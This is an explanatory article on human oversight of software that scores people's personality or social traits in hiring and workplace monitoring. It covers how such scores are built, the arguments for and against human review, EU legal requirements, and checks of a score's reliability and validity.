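# Human oversight of automated systems that infer personality or social traits

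## What these systems infer and what human oversight means

Trait inference means estimating a lasting personal quality, such as agreeableness, from data about a person's behaviour, words, face or records. The software gives each person a trait score, usually a number or a label, which an institution uses to help decide whom to interview or how to manage its staff. Human oversight means watching such a system and stepping in to reduce the harm it does.

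A hypothetical employer has 2,400 applicants. Each applicant records answers to interview questions, software scores the recordings for cooperativeness from 0 to 100, and the employer does not advance the lowest-scoring 42% (1,008 people). These proportions are close to real ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied some 4 million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, and the vendor's models did not recommend 41.8% of them.

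### From a recording to a decision

Suppose an applicant scores 46 and the cut-off is 50. She first took an asynchronous video interview, answering fixed questions alone in front of a camera. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,876 such videos from 646 people who applied for a fictitious traineeship. Participants had one or two minutes for each answer and only one attempt. To draw out agreeableness, the researchers asked them to recall times when someone had annoyed them and say how they usually reacted.

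Software then turns the speech into text. HireVue, a large vendor of recorded interviews, uses an outside transcription service whose word error rate in English averages below 10%, according to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*. At a rate of 10%, a 300-word answer would contain about 30 wrong, missing or added words. The rate will be higher for some applicants. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) examine a hiring system much like the invented one. They warn that poor audio makes transcripts less accurate, especially when English is not the speaker's first language. This can lower the applicant's score.

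The next step converts the transcript, and sometimes the sound and picture, into numbers called features. Some features are simple counts. A brief from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) describes a 2022 study in which Hickman and colleagues built models from mock interviews with online workers and students. Those models gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who used longer words and fewer words of assent such as "OK", and higher agreeableness scores to people who talked about helping others. An applicant who helps her colleagues every day but uses her two minutes to talk about the project's budget could get a lower agreeableness score from such a model. HireVue's current system instead represents what the applicant said using a modified version of Meta's language model RoBERTa.

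A second calculation, the model, converts the features to a score. Developers set it up in advance using people who already had scores, called labels, and adjusted it until its output was as close to those labels as they could get. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) reports more than 125,000 such ratings, given by the company's interviewers to more than 30,000 earlier answers. The score of 46 is therefore an estimate of the label this applicant would have received if someone had labelled her.

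The meaning of a score of 46 also depends on whether it is a point on a rating scale or a rank. According to a HireVue help page, a percentile score of 75% means that the interview scored higher than 75% of the interview population. A percentile of 46 would put the applicant slightly below the middle of some comparison group, but it wouldn't show how cooperative that group is.

Someone then picks a cut-off for the scores. Pymetrics normally split a 0-to-1 score at 0.5, and HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026) shows scores grouped into tiers, the lowest running from 0 to 33%. Any cut-off gives different results to some people whose scores are nearly the same, such as 0.49 and 0.51 when the split is at 0.5.

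HireVue also states that the hiring company alone makes the final decision. This can be formally true even if nobody at the company opens the applicant's file. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection in their data, because a hiring manager with thousands of applications is unlikely to look further at those the software doesn't recommend.

### Traits, states and the Big Five

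A trait is a tendency that shows up across many situations and over years, while a state is a passing condition such as nervousness. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two emails from an imaginary student named John. In one he is panicking and apologises for bothering his professor, and in the other he is excited and wants to try out two ideas. His personality is the same in both, but a system that read only the first email could easily score him as an anxious person.

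The researchers treat any measured profile as a sum:

observed score = trait + state + measurement error

Harry and colleagues used a language model to profile 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, each of whom had posted in three different forums. About 26% of the variation in scores was between people, and 74% was between posts by the same person. They attribute the larger share to temporary states, but it is safer to treat it as an upper limit on the effect of states, because their calculation does not separate states from measurement error. They argue that noise cannot explain the result, partly because the split was almost the same on all 26 scales and with two different methods of extracting features from the posts. But when the two methods scored the same posts on the same scale, the results had an average correlation of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing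 and 0 is none. They attribute this to calibration, but differences in level or spread do not affect a correlation, so substantial measurement error seems the likelier explanation.

Even if the 74% is heavily discounted, the invented employer still has only one recording of each applicant, made on one day under pressure. If an applicant was curt because she had slept badly, nothing in the file distinguishes that from a curt disposition, and a person who watches the same recording is not much better placed than the software to tell the difference.

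Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five: openness (curiosity and interest in new things), conscientiousness (order and dependability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and consideration) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Some researchers reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. A rival scheme, HEXACO, has six dimensions and adds honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and modesty).

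Agreeableness is the closest of the Big Five traits to cooperativeness, but the two match only loosely. Zhang and colleagues measured agreeableness with a question about being annoyed, and separately had recruiters rate "collegiality", which includes a willingness to adapt one's own activities to help others. Someone may be slow to anger and still never help a colleague. A score for cooperativeness can't be right or wrong until the employer says which of these it means by "cooperative".

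### What the training labels claim

A model can only learn to reproduce its labels, so their origin settles what a score claims about a person.

Some labels are self-reported. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues filled in a 100-item questionnaire, rating each statement from 1 to 5. A model that learns from such answers estimates how applicants would describe themselves. A known weakness of self-description in hiring is that candidates have good reason to flatter themselves, and a model trained on flattering answers would reproduce the flattery.

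Observers can supply the labels instead. In the same study, 12 raters took nine hours of training and scored the videos against written descriptions of behaviour, with at least three raters for each participant. HireVue takes a similar approach. According to one of its help pages, trained behavioural analysts rated several thousand earlier answers for each relevant question. The resulting score estimates how an applicant would strike a trained viewer. Other developers have used untrained viewers. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes video clips that crowd workers labelled by comparing two people at a time, and accurately calls the result "apparent personality". The workers also said whom they would rather invite to an interview, and the trait labels accounted for 91% of the variation in those choices. This suggests that when workers judged the five traits, they were largely recording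 how much they liked someone. Professional recruiters can also give ratings that reflect one overall impression. When Zhang and colleagues had recruiters rate integrity, collegiality, two other competencies and overall performance, all five ratings formed a single statistical factor.

Self-reports and observers' ratings agree only modestly. With questions written to bring out each trait, Zhang and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility. The invented employer can serve as a rough illustration of the agreeableness figure. Suppose one model perfectly reproduces the 2,400 applicants' self-reports, another perfectly reproduces observers' ratings, and each rejects the lowest 42%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.25, only about 515 people appear on both lists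 of 1,008 rejected applicants. Roughly 490 people on each list would have advanced under the other model, even though both models reproduce their ratings without error.

Another kind of label involves no judgement of personality. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client role, using the game play of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database for contrast. A high score from such a model means that the applicant resembles people who already have the job. The resemblance may be in cooperativeness, age or familiarity with computer games. In 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge warned that tools sold as finding "culture fit" are likely to give the best ratings to candidates who most resemble the existing workforce.

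### Inputs and current uses

Hiring is the best-documented use. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says the company uses AI to score interviews and games, and its help pages describe the games as measuring cognitive skills, emotional intelligence or personality. Although applicants appear on video, HireVue scores only their words. It used to analyse faces too, but SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* reports that the company stopped in March 2020, after internal research found that the visual analysis no longer added significant value.

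Other vendors continued to analyse faces. The Cambridge researchers described tools that use facial expression, speech patterns and vocabulary to produce Big Five scores, and worked with students who built a demonstration version. It gave radically different personality readings when the lighting, the background or the person's clothes changed.

With language models, systems can now infer traits from any text a person has written or spoken, including CVs and social media posts like those in the Reddit study. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites one model, built on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts, whose HEXACO estimates correlated with the measured traits at 0.37 on average. The estimates and the measured traits therefore share about 14% of their variation (0.37 squared). Estimates with that level of accuracy provide some information about a large group but very little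 about one applicant.

Staff monitoring often uses the sound of people at work as input. Burger King has been testing headsets with an OpenAI-powered assistant in 500 US restaurants. Durbin (2026) reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the system can track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. Fisher (2026), in *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*, writes of "friendliness scores" and traces the practice to call centres. Burger King told Durbin that the tool is for coaching and is "not about scoring individuals". The disagreement is partly about what to call the number. Counting how often a shift says "please" measures an act, but once a manager reads the count as one worker's friendliness, it becomes a crude trait score.

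Burger King's system is one of several. In *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, Waite (2026) found that fast-food companies turn the warmth of workers' greetings to customers into data for ranking and disciplining them. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade-press summary of the same investigation, adds that some monitoring systems give workers individual scores that can affect their scheduling and job security.

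### Human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. For oversight to be deliberate, the organisation has to assign it to particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. A manager who happens to glance at the scores does not meet this definition. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an organisation cannot establish its effectiveness by counting completed reviews.

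The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) has a similar definition and distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person has the power and position to improve decisions and is not there as a formality. It is "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. The meanings overlap, but an employer has to approach them differently. It can give a reviewer, the person who examines an individual score, enough time and the authority to override the system's recommendation. It then has to measure whether fewer people are wrongly turned away.

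Putting a human in the process does not guarantee effective oversight. Waite interviewed Corrin Kearney, a Domino's driver captain in Texas, whose store uses an app that scores each delivery trip from 0 to 100. Kearney has to write up other drivers, and says the app penalises sudden braking even when braking prevents a collision. The app scores driving, not personality, but a hiring manager who must act on a cooperativeness score would be in much the same position.

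The invented employer could oversee its system at several points. It could have a reviewer examine individual cases before a decision takes effect. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager checks the transcript's error rate, the sound quality and any accent or dialect that may have caused errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. Such a check might well save the applicant who scored 46 from rejection if the software transcribed her answers wrongly. But watching the recordings of all 1,008 rejected applicants, each with six two-minute answers, would take about 200 hours.

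Supervising the system's overall behaviour is different from checking single outputs, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. In what they call systemic oversight, technicians track the scores of different groups over time and can shut the scoring down. In compliance oversight, compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. A technician may find that applicants with a certain accent score five points lower on average, a pattern that cannot be seen in any one file, but she cannot tell from the average which of those applicants deserved to advance.

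Review on appeal starts when the person judged asks for it. Gaube and colleagues don't treat it as a separate layer, though the European Union paper includes feedback from affected individuals among its practical approaches. An appeal can bring in facts that nobody inside the company had, such as a broken microphone or a bereavement that week. But it depends on applicants knowing that a score played a part and having the energy to object. It will also miss scores that were too high, since nobody appeals against those.

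Everyone who oversees these systems is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. One of the flawed assumptions about oversight listed in the European Union paper is that automation does not influence human judgement.

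## Deciding whether a person must review the judgement

Whether the invented employer should spend 200 hours reviewing its 1,008 rejected applicants depends on what a reviewer would add. There are four main arguments for having one: she may catch errors, she may learn facts the model wasn't given, she can give reasons and answer for them, and institutions may owe people judgement by someone who can understand them. Only some of these arguments depend on her being more accurate than the software, so evidence about accuracy can't settle the question alone.

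### What a reviewer could add

The simplest argument for review is that a person can correct errors. A reviewer who plays the recording of the applicant who scored 46 may find that the transcript is garbled, and can then set the score aside. This works only if reviewers can see the mistakes and correct them without wrongly changing too many accurate scores. A model that marks people down for talking about budgets is much harder to spot than a garbled transcript, because each applicant's file looks in order.

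Some evidence suggests that reviewers can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Some of the scores shown to staff were wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though departing from it could require a supervisor's approval. But they could also compare the score with the caller's account. A hiring manager who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with, so the finding applies to hiring only if reviewers open the recording.

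This argument does depend on accuracy, though less heavily than it first seems. The reviewer doesn't have to predict better than the software across all 2,400 applicants. She has to be right often enough in the cases where she overrides it. Let p be the share of her overrides that rescue someone the software wrongly rejected, b the harm she avoids each time she does so, and c the cost of advancing someone it rightly rejected. Her overrides do more good than harm when

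p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

If wrongly rejecting an applicant is as bad as wrongly advancing one, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right for them to do more good than harm. At a first screening, however, advancing the wrong person may lead only to one unnecessary interview. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as that, the threshold falls to one in five, so if she reinstates 50 applicants, only 11 need to deserve it. The threshold rises again if the next round has a fixed number of places, because each applicant she reinstates then displaces someone else.

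The second argument is that a reviewer may know something the model was never given. In a famous example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would trust the observer. Similarly, a reviewer may know that the applicant has been bereaved or that the microphone failed halfway through. In this form, the argument is still about making better predictions.

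Another form of the argument for human review isn't about prediction. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the computer scientist Reuben Binns starts from Aristotle's remark that general rules can't judge some things correctly, including human behaviour. Lawyers call the resulting ideal individualised justice, which requires an institution to assess each person on her own circumstances rather than only on what similar people did before. Binns gives this as one reason to keep a human in the loop, since a person can look at information the algorithm leaves out and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways it can't. On this view, the bereaved applicant has a complaint if nobody considered her bereavement, even if considering such things made the employer's predictions slightly worse overall.

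The argument from individual justice is good. An employer that takes it seriously should ask applicants whether anything affected their interview, and have someone read the replies before it rejects anybody. Watching the recordings is a more obvious policy, but a recording wouldn't show that an applicant had been bereaved.

A reviewer may also fail to give each case individual attention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who effectively applies a short rule is generalising about defendants, just as a formula does. The paper still supports a role for human discretion, partly for moral reasons and partly because data can be wrong or a case unusual. But an institution can't assume that a case received individual attention just because a person decided it.

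The third argument for human review is that a person can give reasons and answer for them. An applicant who asks why she was turned down wants a justification, such as "you gave no example of helping a colleague, and this job is mostly helping colleagues". She can dispute this by saying that she did give an example, or that the job doesn't involve helping colleagues. Even a reviewer who predicts no better than the software can listen, reconsider the decision, and face consequences if she keeps giving bad reasons.

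The argument does require the manager's reasons to be the real ones. If the employer rejects everyone below 50 and a manager writes an explanation afterwards, she is explaining a decision she didn't make. The argument also doesn't clearly favour having a person review every file. A head of recruitment could publish the rule, explain why the employer thinks it fair, and answer for it in public without reviewing any recordings. That seems enough for a simple rule, such as requiring a driving licence. But the head of recruitment probably can't explain why an applicant scored 46 for cooperativeness, and so can't defend that result.

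The last argument is that people deserve judgement by someone capable of understanding them. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) report three experiments on how people see justice in algorithmic decisions, which found concerns about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Concerns about indignity can remain even when the percentage is correct, and they seem more fitting for trait scores than for most others. A lender who refuses a loan over missed payments judges what someone did, while an employer who rejects an applicant as uncooperative judges what she is like. It is natural to think that a judgement of the second kind should come from someone who knows what cooperating with difficult people involves.

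It is difficult to say when institutions owe people human review. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that European law had embraced a right to a human decision and American law was moving the same way, although no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Hardly anyone thinks a person must review a spam filter's decision for the sender's sake. Human review also adds little when a tired recruiter skims a CV for a few seconds, because she hardly understands the applicant. The argument for review seems weak at the first screening of a large pool and much stronger when a trait judgement could end someone's employment, where the employer can reasonably be expected to have a real conversation with them.

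Public opinion gives some support to requiring human review. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave 777 people in the United States one of four hypothetical cases and asked how acceptable human and automated decision-making would be. In the hiring case, which concerned the risk of hiring a poor fit, 75.8% found human decisions acceptable, compared with 44.3% for automated ones. The gap was nearly as wide for mortgages (72.5% against 46.2%) and narrower for prison sentences (45.7% against 32.9%). There was no significant difference for medical insurance (49% against 48%).

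Participants who preferred human decisions often said that a person can weigh soft skills and circumstances that the data do not capture. They also worried about human bias, including a preference for candidates who resemble the interviewer. So the study does not show that people want human judgement regardless of its drawbacks, and the insurance result is evidence against a general demand for it. Participants rated human and automated decisions separately, and were not asked about an automated score that a person then reviews, which is what most employers would offer.

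### Formulas and experts

The main objection to human review is that people are often worse at such judgements than a formula. Meehl made this case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts' judgement with fixed rules applied to the same kind of evidence about a person. A rule can be as simple as adding up scores. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the rule predicted as well as the expert or better.

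*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students to compare predictions made by formulas with those made by experts. To keep the comparison fair, the formula could never use information that the expert lacked, though in many of the studies the expert had more. The average correlations between prediction and outcome were as follows.

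| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula accounts for about 19% of the variation in job performance between people, and the experts for about 8% (0.44 squared and 0.28 squared). Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring 30% of its applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the evidence. The formula did better in 24 of the 25 comparisons they list. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings did much better. However, with the strictest correction for fitting a formula too closely to its sample, the formula's average advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though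 it did not reverse for any.

The main explanation for why formulas can predict better than experts is that experts are inconsistent. An expert gives more weight to past achievements for one candidate and to the interview for the next, usually on a hunch, and these hunches are wrong too often to improve accuracy overall. Research has found that experts' departures from a consistent rule contained little or no extra insight. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements tends to predict better than the expert, because it applies her general policy consistently. A trait-inference system trained on human ratings is a formula of this kind, so it could in principle predict better than the people who gave the ratings.

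*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Monash University, reports a field experiment with 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs advertised in the United States in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to record answers alone, 94 to a live online interview, and 667 to a control group that only had to click a link to confirm interest. Within the recorded group, they also varied whether the interview used audio or video and whether applicants expected a person or AI to assess it.

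The researchers then had 1,019 of the recorded interviews scored twice, regardless of what the applicants had expected. At least one of four professional recruiters watched or listened to each interview, while a commercial AI tool used only the transcript. The paper doesn't name the vendor, but its description of the model and training data closely matches HireVue's. The recruiters and the tool scored the same competencies, such as dependability and composure, and their scores were averaged across five questions.

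About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found that around 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation above average were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one than average applicants, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were used together, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

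The recruiters also seemed to form an impression early and keep it. Their score for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Their scores drifted over the working day and seemed to become less predictive. Men were 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42% of the AI's top tenth. The recruiters' list was therefore closer to the make-up of the pool, though Avery and colleagues present the difference mostly as a point in the AI's favour. One can't tell which list was biased without knowing who would have done the jobs well.

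### How far the objection reaches

This is a serious case against letting managers override scores at will, but a weaker case against review itself.

Kuncel and colleagues compared ways of combining evidence, much of which came from people. Their formulas used cognitive tests, structured interviews and exercises that trained assessors had rated. They say that people collect information effectively but combine it badly. Their result is about how to combine good measurements, so it doesn't show that a cooperativeness score taken from one recording is a good measurement. If it isn't, applying the score consistently will keep rejecting the wrong people.

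Avery and colleagues did compare an AI's scoring of interviews with that of human recruiters, so their result is more relevant to the invented employer. But the AI's advantage was small in absolute terms. Its scores accounted for 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' scores for 0.6%. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. Avery and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI predicts success "substantially better", which is a fair description of the ratio but misleading about how well either one predicted success. An applicant one standard deviation above average on the AI's scale had about a 51% chance of finding a new job, and one equally far below average still had about a 37% chance.

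The outcome, finding a new job somewhere within a year, also isn't the same as working well in the job advertised, and it is weak evidence of cooperativeness. It may even favour the AI, because the platform that supplied the scores serves more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies. Some applicants may have found work, or failed to, because another employer used the same tool. It's impossible to tell from the paper how often that happened.

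No group in the experiment had a recruiter review the AI's scores. Recruiters and the software worked separately, so the experiment did not test what happens when a reviewer steps in because the transcript is nonsense. The tool also produced no score for 25 people because their answers were too short, and in a real hiring round somebody would have had to decide what to do with them.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove human bias. She may overturn rejections of applicants who remind her of herself, and in experiments people who see a biased recommendation often follow it. The sensible response is to let her override the system only for reasons written down beforehand, such as a failed recording or relevant facts the system never had. This leaves much less room for the hunches that do badly in Kuncel and colleagues' data, while still letting her act when the system missed a decisive fact.

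The objection does little to weaken the arguments about individual justice, reasons and understanding, since none of them rests on the claim that reviewers predict better. But if review for the sake of dignity makes selection less accurate, some applicants who would have done well lose out to others who wouldn't, and they have a claim to fair treatment too. How much accuracy to give up is a moral question, and the answer should depend on what is at stake for the person judged.

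In the Monash experiment, applicants who expected AI to assess their recording were only 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview than those who expected a human to do it, a difference that could easily be chance. Having to record answers alone put people off far more. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% in the small live group and 85% who clicked the link in the control group. In a separate survey of 606 people, those offered a recorded interview rated the process less fair than those offered a live one, at 6.6 against 7.8 out of 10. People who want a job may put up with an assessor they dislike, so these results don't refute the opinion survey, but they do suggest that a reviewer whom applicants never meet will do little to make them feel fairly treated.

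On balance, the accuracy arguments support reviewing only cases where the reviewer has a specific reason to know better than the system. The argument from reasons supports having a named person who can defend each rejection. None of these arguments supports inviting reviewers to second-guess every score.

### When the law requires review

In the European Union, the rule most directly relevant to individual decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without any human intervention.

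Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the institution, when a law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An institution that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse.

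Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a manager can't avoid the article just by clicking "confirm" on each decision. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and it declined to say in detail. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that,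 on this view, the agency would owe her nothing because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning fits hiring rather well. HireVue says that the hiring company alone makes the final decision, which resembles the argument that SCHUFA lost. One difference is that SCHUFA sold its own scores to many lenders, whereas an interview vendor may simply process data on an employer's instructions. In that case, if nobody seriously considers the applicants below the cut-off, the employer's own rejection would be the automated decision, and the responsibility would fall on the employer instead of the vendor.

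The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 6 refers to a list of such uses in Annex III. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the employment entry includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, inform promotion or dismissal, monitor workers' performance and behaviour, or allocate tasks on the basis of "personal traits or characteristics". A friendliness score used to help assign shifts would probably be covered.

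Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which EU law defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour. A system that scores applicants for cooperativeness does this, so it seems very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

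Keeping a human at the end of the process doesn't exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026 in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system may be high-risk even where a recruiter remains formally responsible, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

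Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to examine every case before a decision takes effect. An employer could have a competent person overseeing the whole system and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody considered the individual applicants.

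The AI Act's duties do not yet apply to these uses. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament approved this amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July.

If a system is on the market or in use before that date, the Act's oversight duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that starts using a cooperativeness score in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore stay outside these duties indefinitely, but it would still be subject to Article 22.

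### A procedure for the 2,400 applicants

An institution can decide how much review it needs by working through five steps.

1. **Find out what the score does to people.** If it only suggested topics for a later interview, an occasional check of the whole system would be enough. Here it costs 1,008 people their chance of a job, which is significant by any standard.

2. **Find out how closely decisions follow the score.** The job description of the person who signs off is a poor guide. The employer should count how many applicants below the cut-off have ever advanced. In this case the answer is none, so the score is making the decision.

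3. **Check whether the law already settles it.** If the employer is in the EU, it needs either a person who genuinely decides each rejection or one of the exceptions in Article 22. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. With 2,400 that is difficult to argue, since four reviewers could watch every rejected applicant's recording in about 50 hours each. The employer should have them do so before any rejection goes out, or stop using the score to reject people. Elsewhere, local law may impose duties of its own, and if it doesn't, the employer can be more selective.

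4. **Pick out the cases where a reviewer is likely to know better.** These include recordings with poor sound or doubtful transcripts, answers too short to score, and applicants who reported a problem when the employer asked. Scores just under the cut-off belong here too, because a small error could have changed the result. If this came to 150 files, reviewing them at 12 minutes each would take 30 hours. The other 858 applicants should be able to ask for a review.

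5. **Name someone who will answer for every rejection, including those that nobody reviewed.** Before the letters go out, she should take a few files at random and try to write the applicant a reason that she would be willing to defend in person. If the best she can manage is "the system gave you 46", the employer isn't ready to reject anyone on that score.

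## Checking whether the score measures the trait

An employer cannot defend rejecting an applicant for a low cooperativeness score without evidence that the score measures cooperativeness. The employer can check whether the score repeats when the same person is assessed again, stays the same when irrelevant details change, agrees with other measures of cooperativeness, differs from scores for other traits, and predicts how people later behave.

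Repeating the score and varying irrelevant details test reliability, which is how consistent a measurement stays when conditions that should not affect it change. The remaining checks test validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the trait or using it to predict an outcome. Reliability is easier to test, and a score that changes a lot from day to day can't be a good guide to a lasting trait. But a reliable score may still not measure the trait. An employer who measured applicants' heights repeatedly would get almost the same results each time but learn nothing about how cooperative the applicants are.

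### Reading a correlation

Vendors and researchers usually report these checks as correlations. A correlation of 0.5 sounds respectable, but it is hard to see what it means for the people involved. One way to translate it is to ask how many people would be above the median on one measurement and below it on the other. If the two measurements are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and plotted together they form an oval cloud), the answer is

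share on opposite sides = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

The formula comes from geometry. With suitable scaling, each person is a point in a round cloud, and the two measurements are directions across it, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. Each measurement's median is a line through the centre, at right angles to that measurement's direction. The two median lines cut the cloud into four wedges. The measurements disagree in two of the wedges, each as wide as the angle between the directions. When r is 0.5, that angle is 60 degrees, so the measurements disagree across 120 of the 360 degrees, or for a third of the people.

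| Correlation | People on opposite sides of the median | Out of 2,400 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 967 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 800 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 608 |
| 0.90 | 14% | 345 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 243 |

Two unrelated measurements would disagree about half the applicants, or 1,200 people. The formula applies to two scorings of one recording, two different tests, or a score and the true trait. In the last case, r has to be an informed guess because nobody can observe the true trait.

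### Repeatability

The easiest test is to score the same recording twice and check that the scores match. A conventional model passes automatically because it applies fixed weights to fixed features, but a language model may not, since it generates words partly at random.

Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, measured the effect with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They transcribed 685 people's answers to eight interview questions for a mock traineeship and had the models rate each person's extraversion and conscientiousness from 1 to 5. When GPT-4 rated the same transcripts again, its ratings correlated with the first set at 0.79 for extraversion and 0.61 for conscientiousness. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.48. At a correlation of 0.61, rating the same transcripts again would move about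 29% of people from one side of the median to the other, or roughly 700 of the invented employer's applicants.

This kind of noise is fairly easy to reduce. If the errors in each reading are independent, averaging five readings would raise the 0.61 to about 0.89. Developers can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. GPT-4's ratings became more consistent at lower temperatures, but its extraversion ratings also agreed less with those of human observers. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

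The campaign group Privacy International found this problem in two recruitment platforms on sale, Manatal and Talenteria, which it tested in January and February 2026 for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). It created ten identical job listings and ten applicants with the same CV, then sent one applicant to each listing. On both platforms the match scores differed between identical applications, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The scores rate how well a CV fits a job, not personality, so for personality scoring the result is only a warning about how such products can behave. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that qualified people also sometimes judge the same CV differently. That is true, but it is a poor defence of a product that employers buy partly for consistency. According to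 Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the group used free trial accounts, so others can repeat the test cheaply.

A harder test is to interview the same people again. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, which covers most of the checks in this section, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) had 99 students answer the same questions twice, about 16 days apart on average. Averaged across traits, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.50 for models trained on observers' ratings and 0.46 for models trained on self-reports. At that level, about a third of the students would have moved from one side of the median to the other between interviews. The correlations varied widely by trait. For the models trained on observers' ratings, the correlation was 0.70 for extraversion but only 0.23 for emotional stability.

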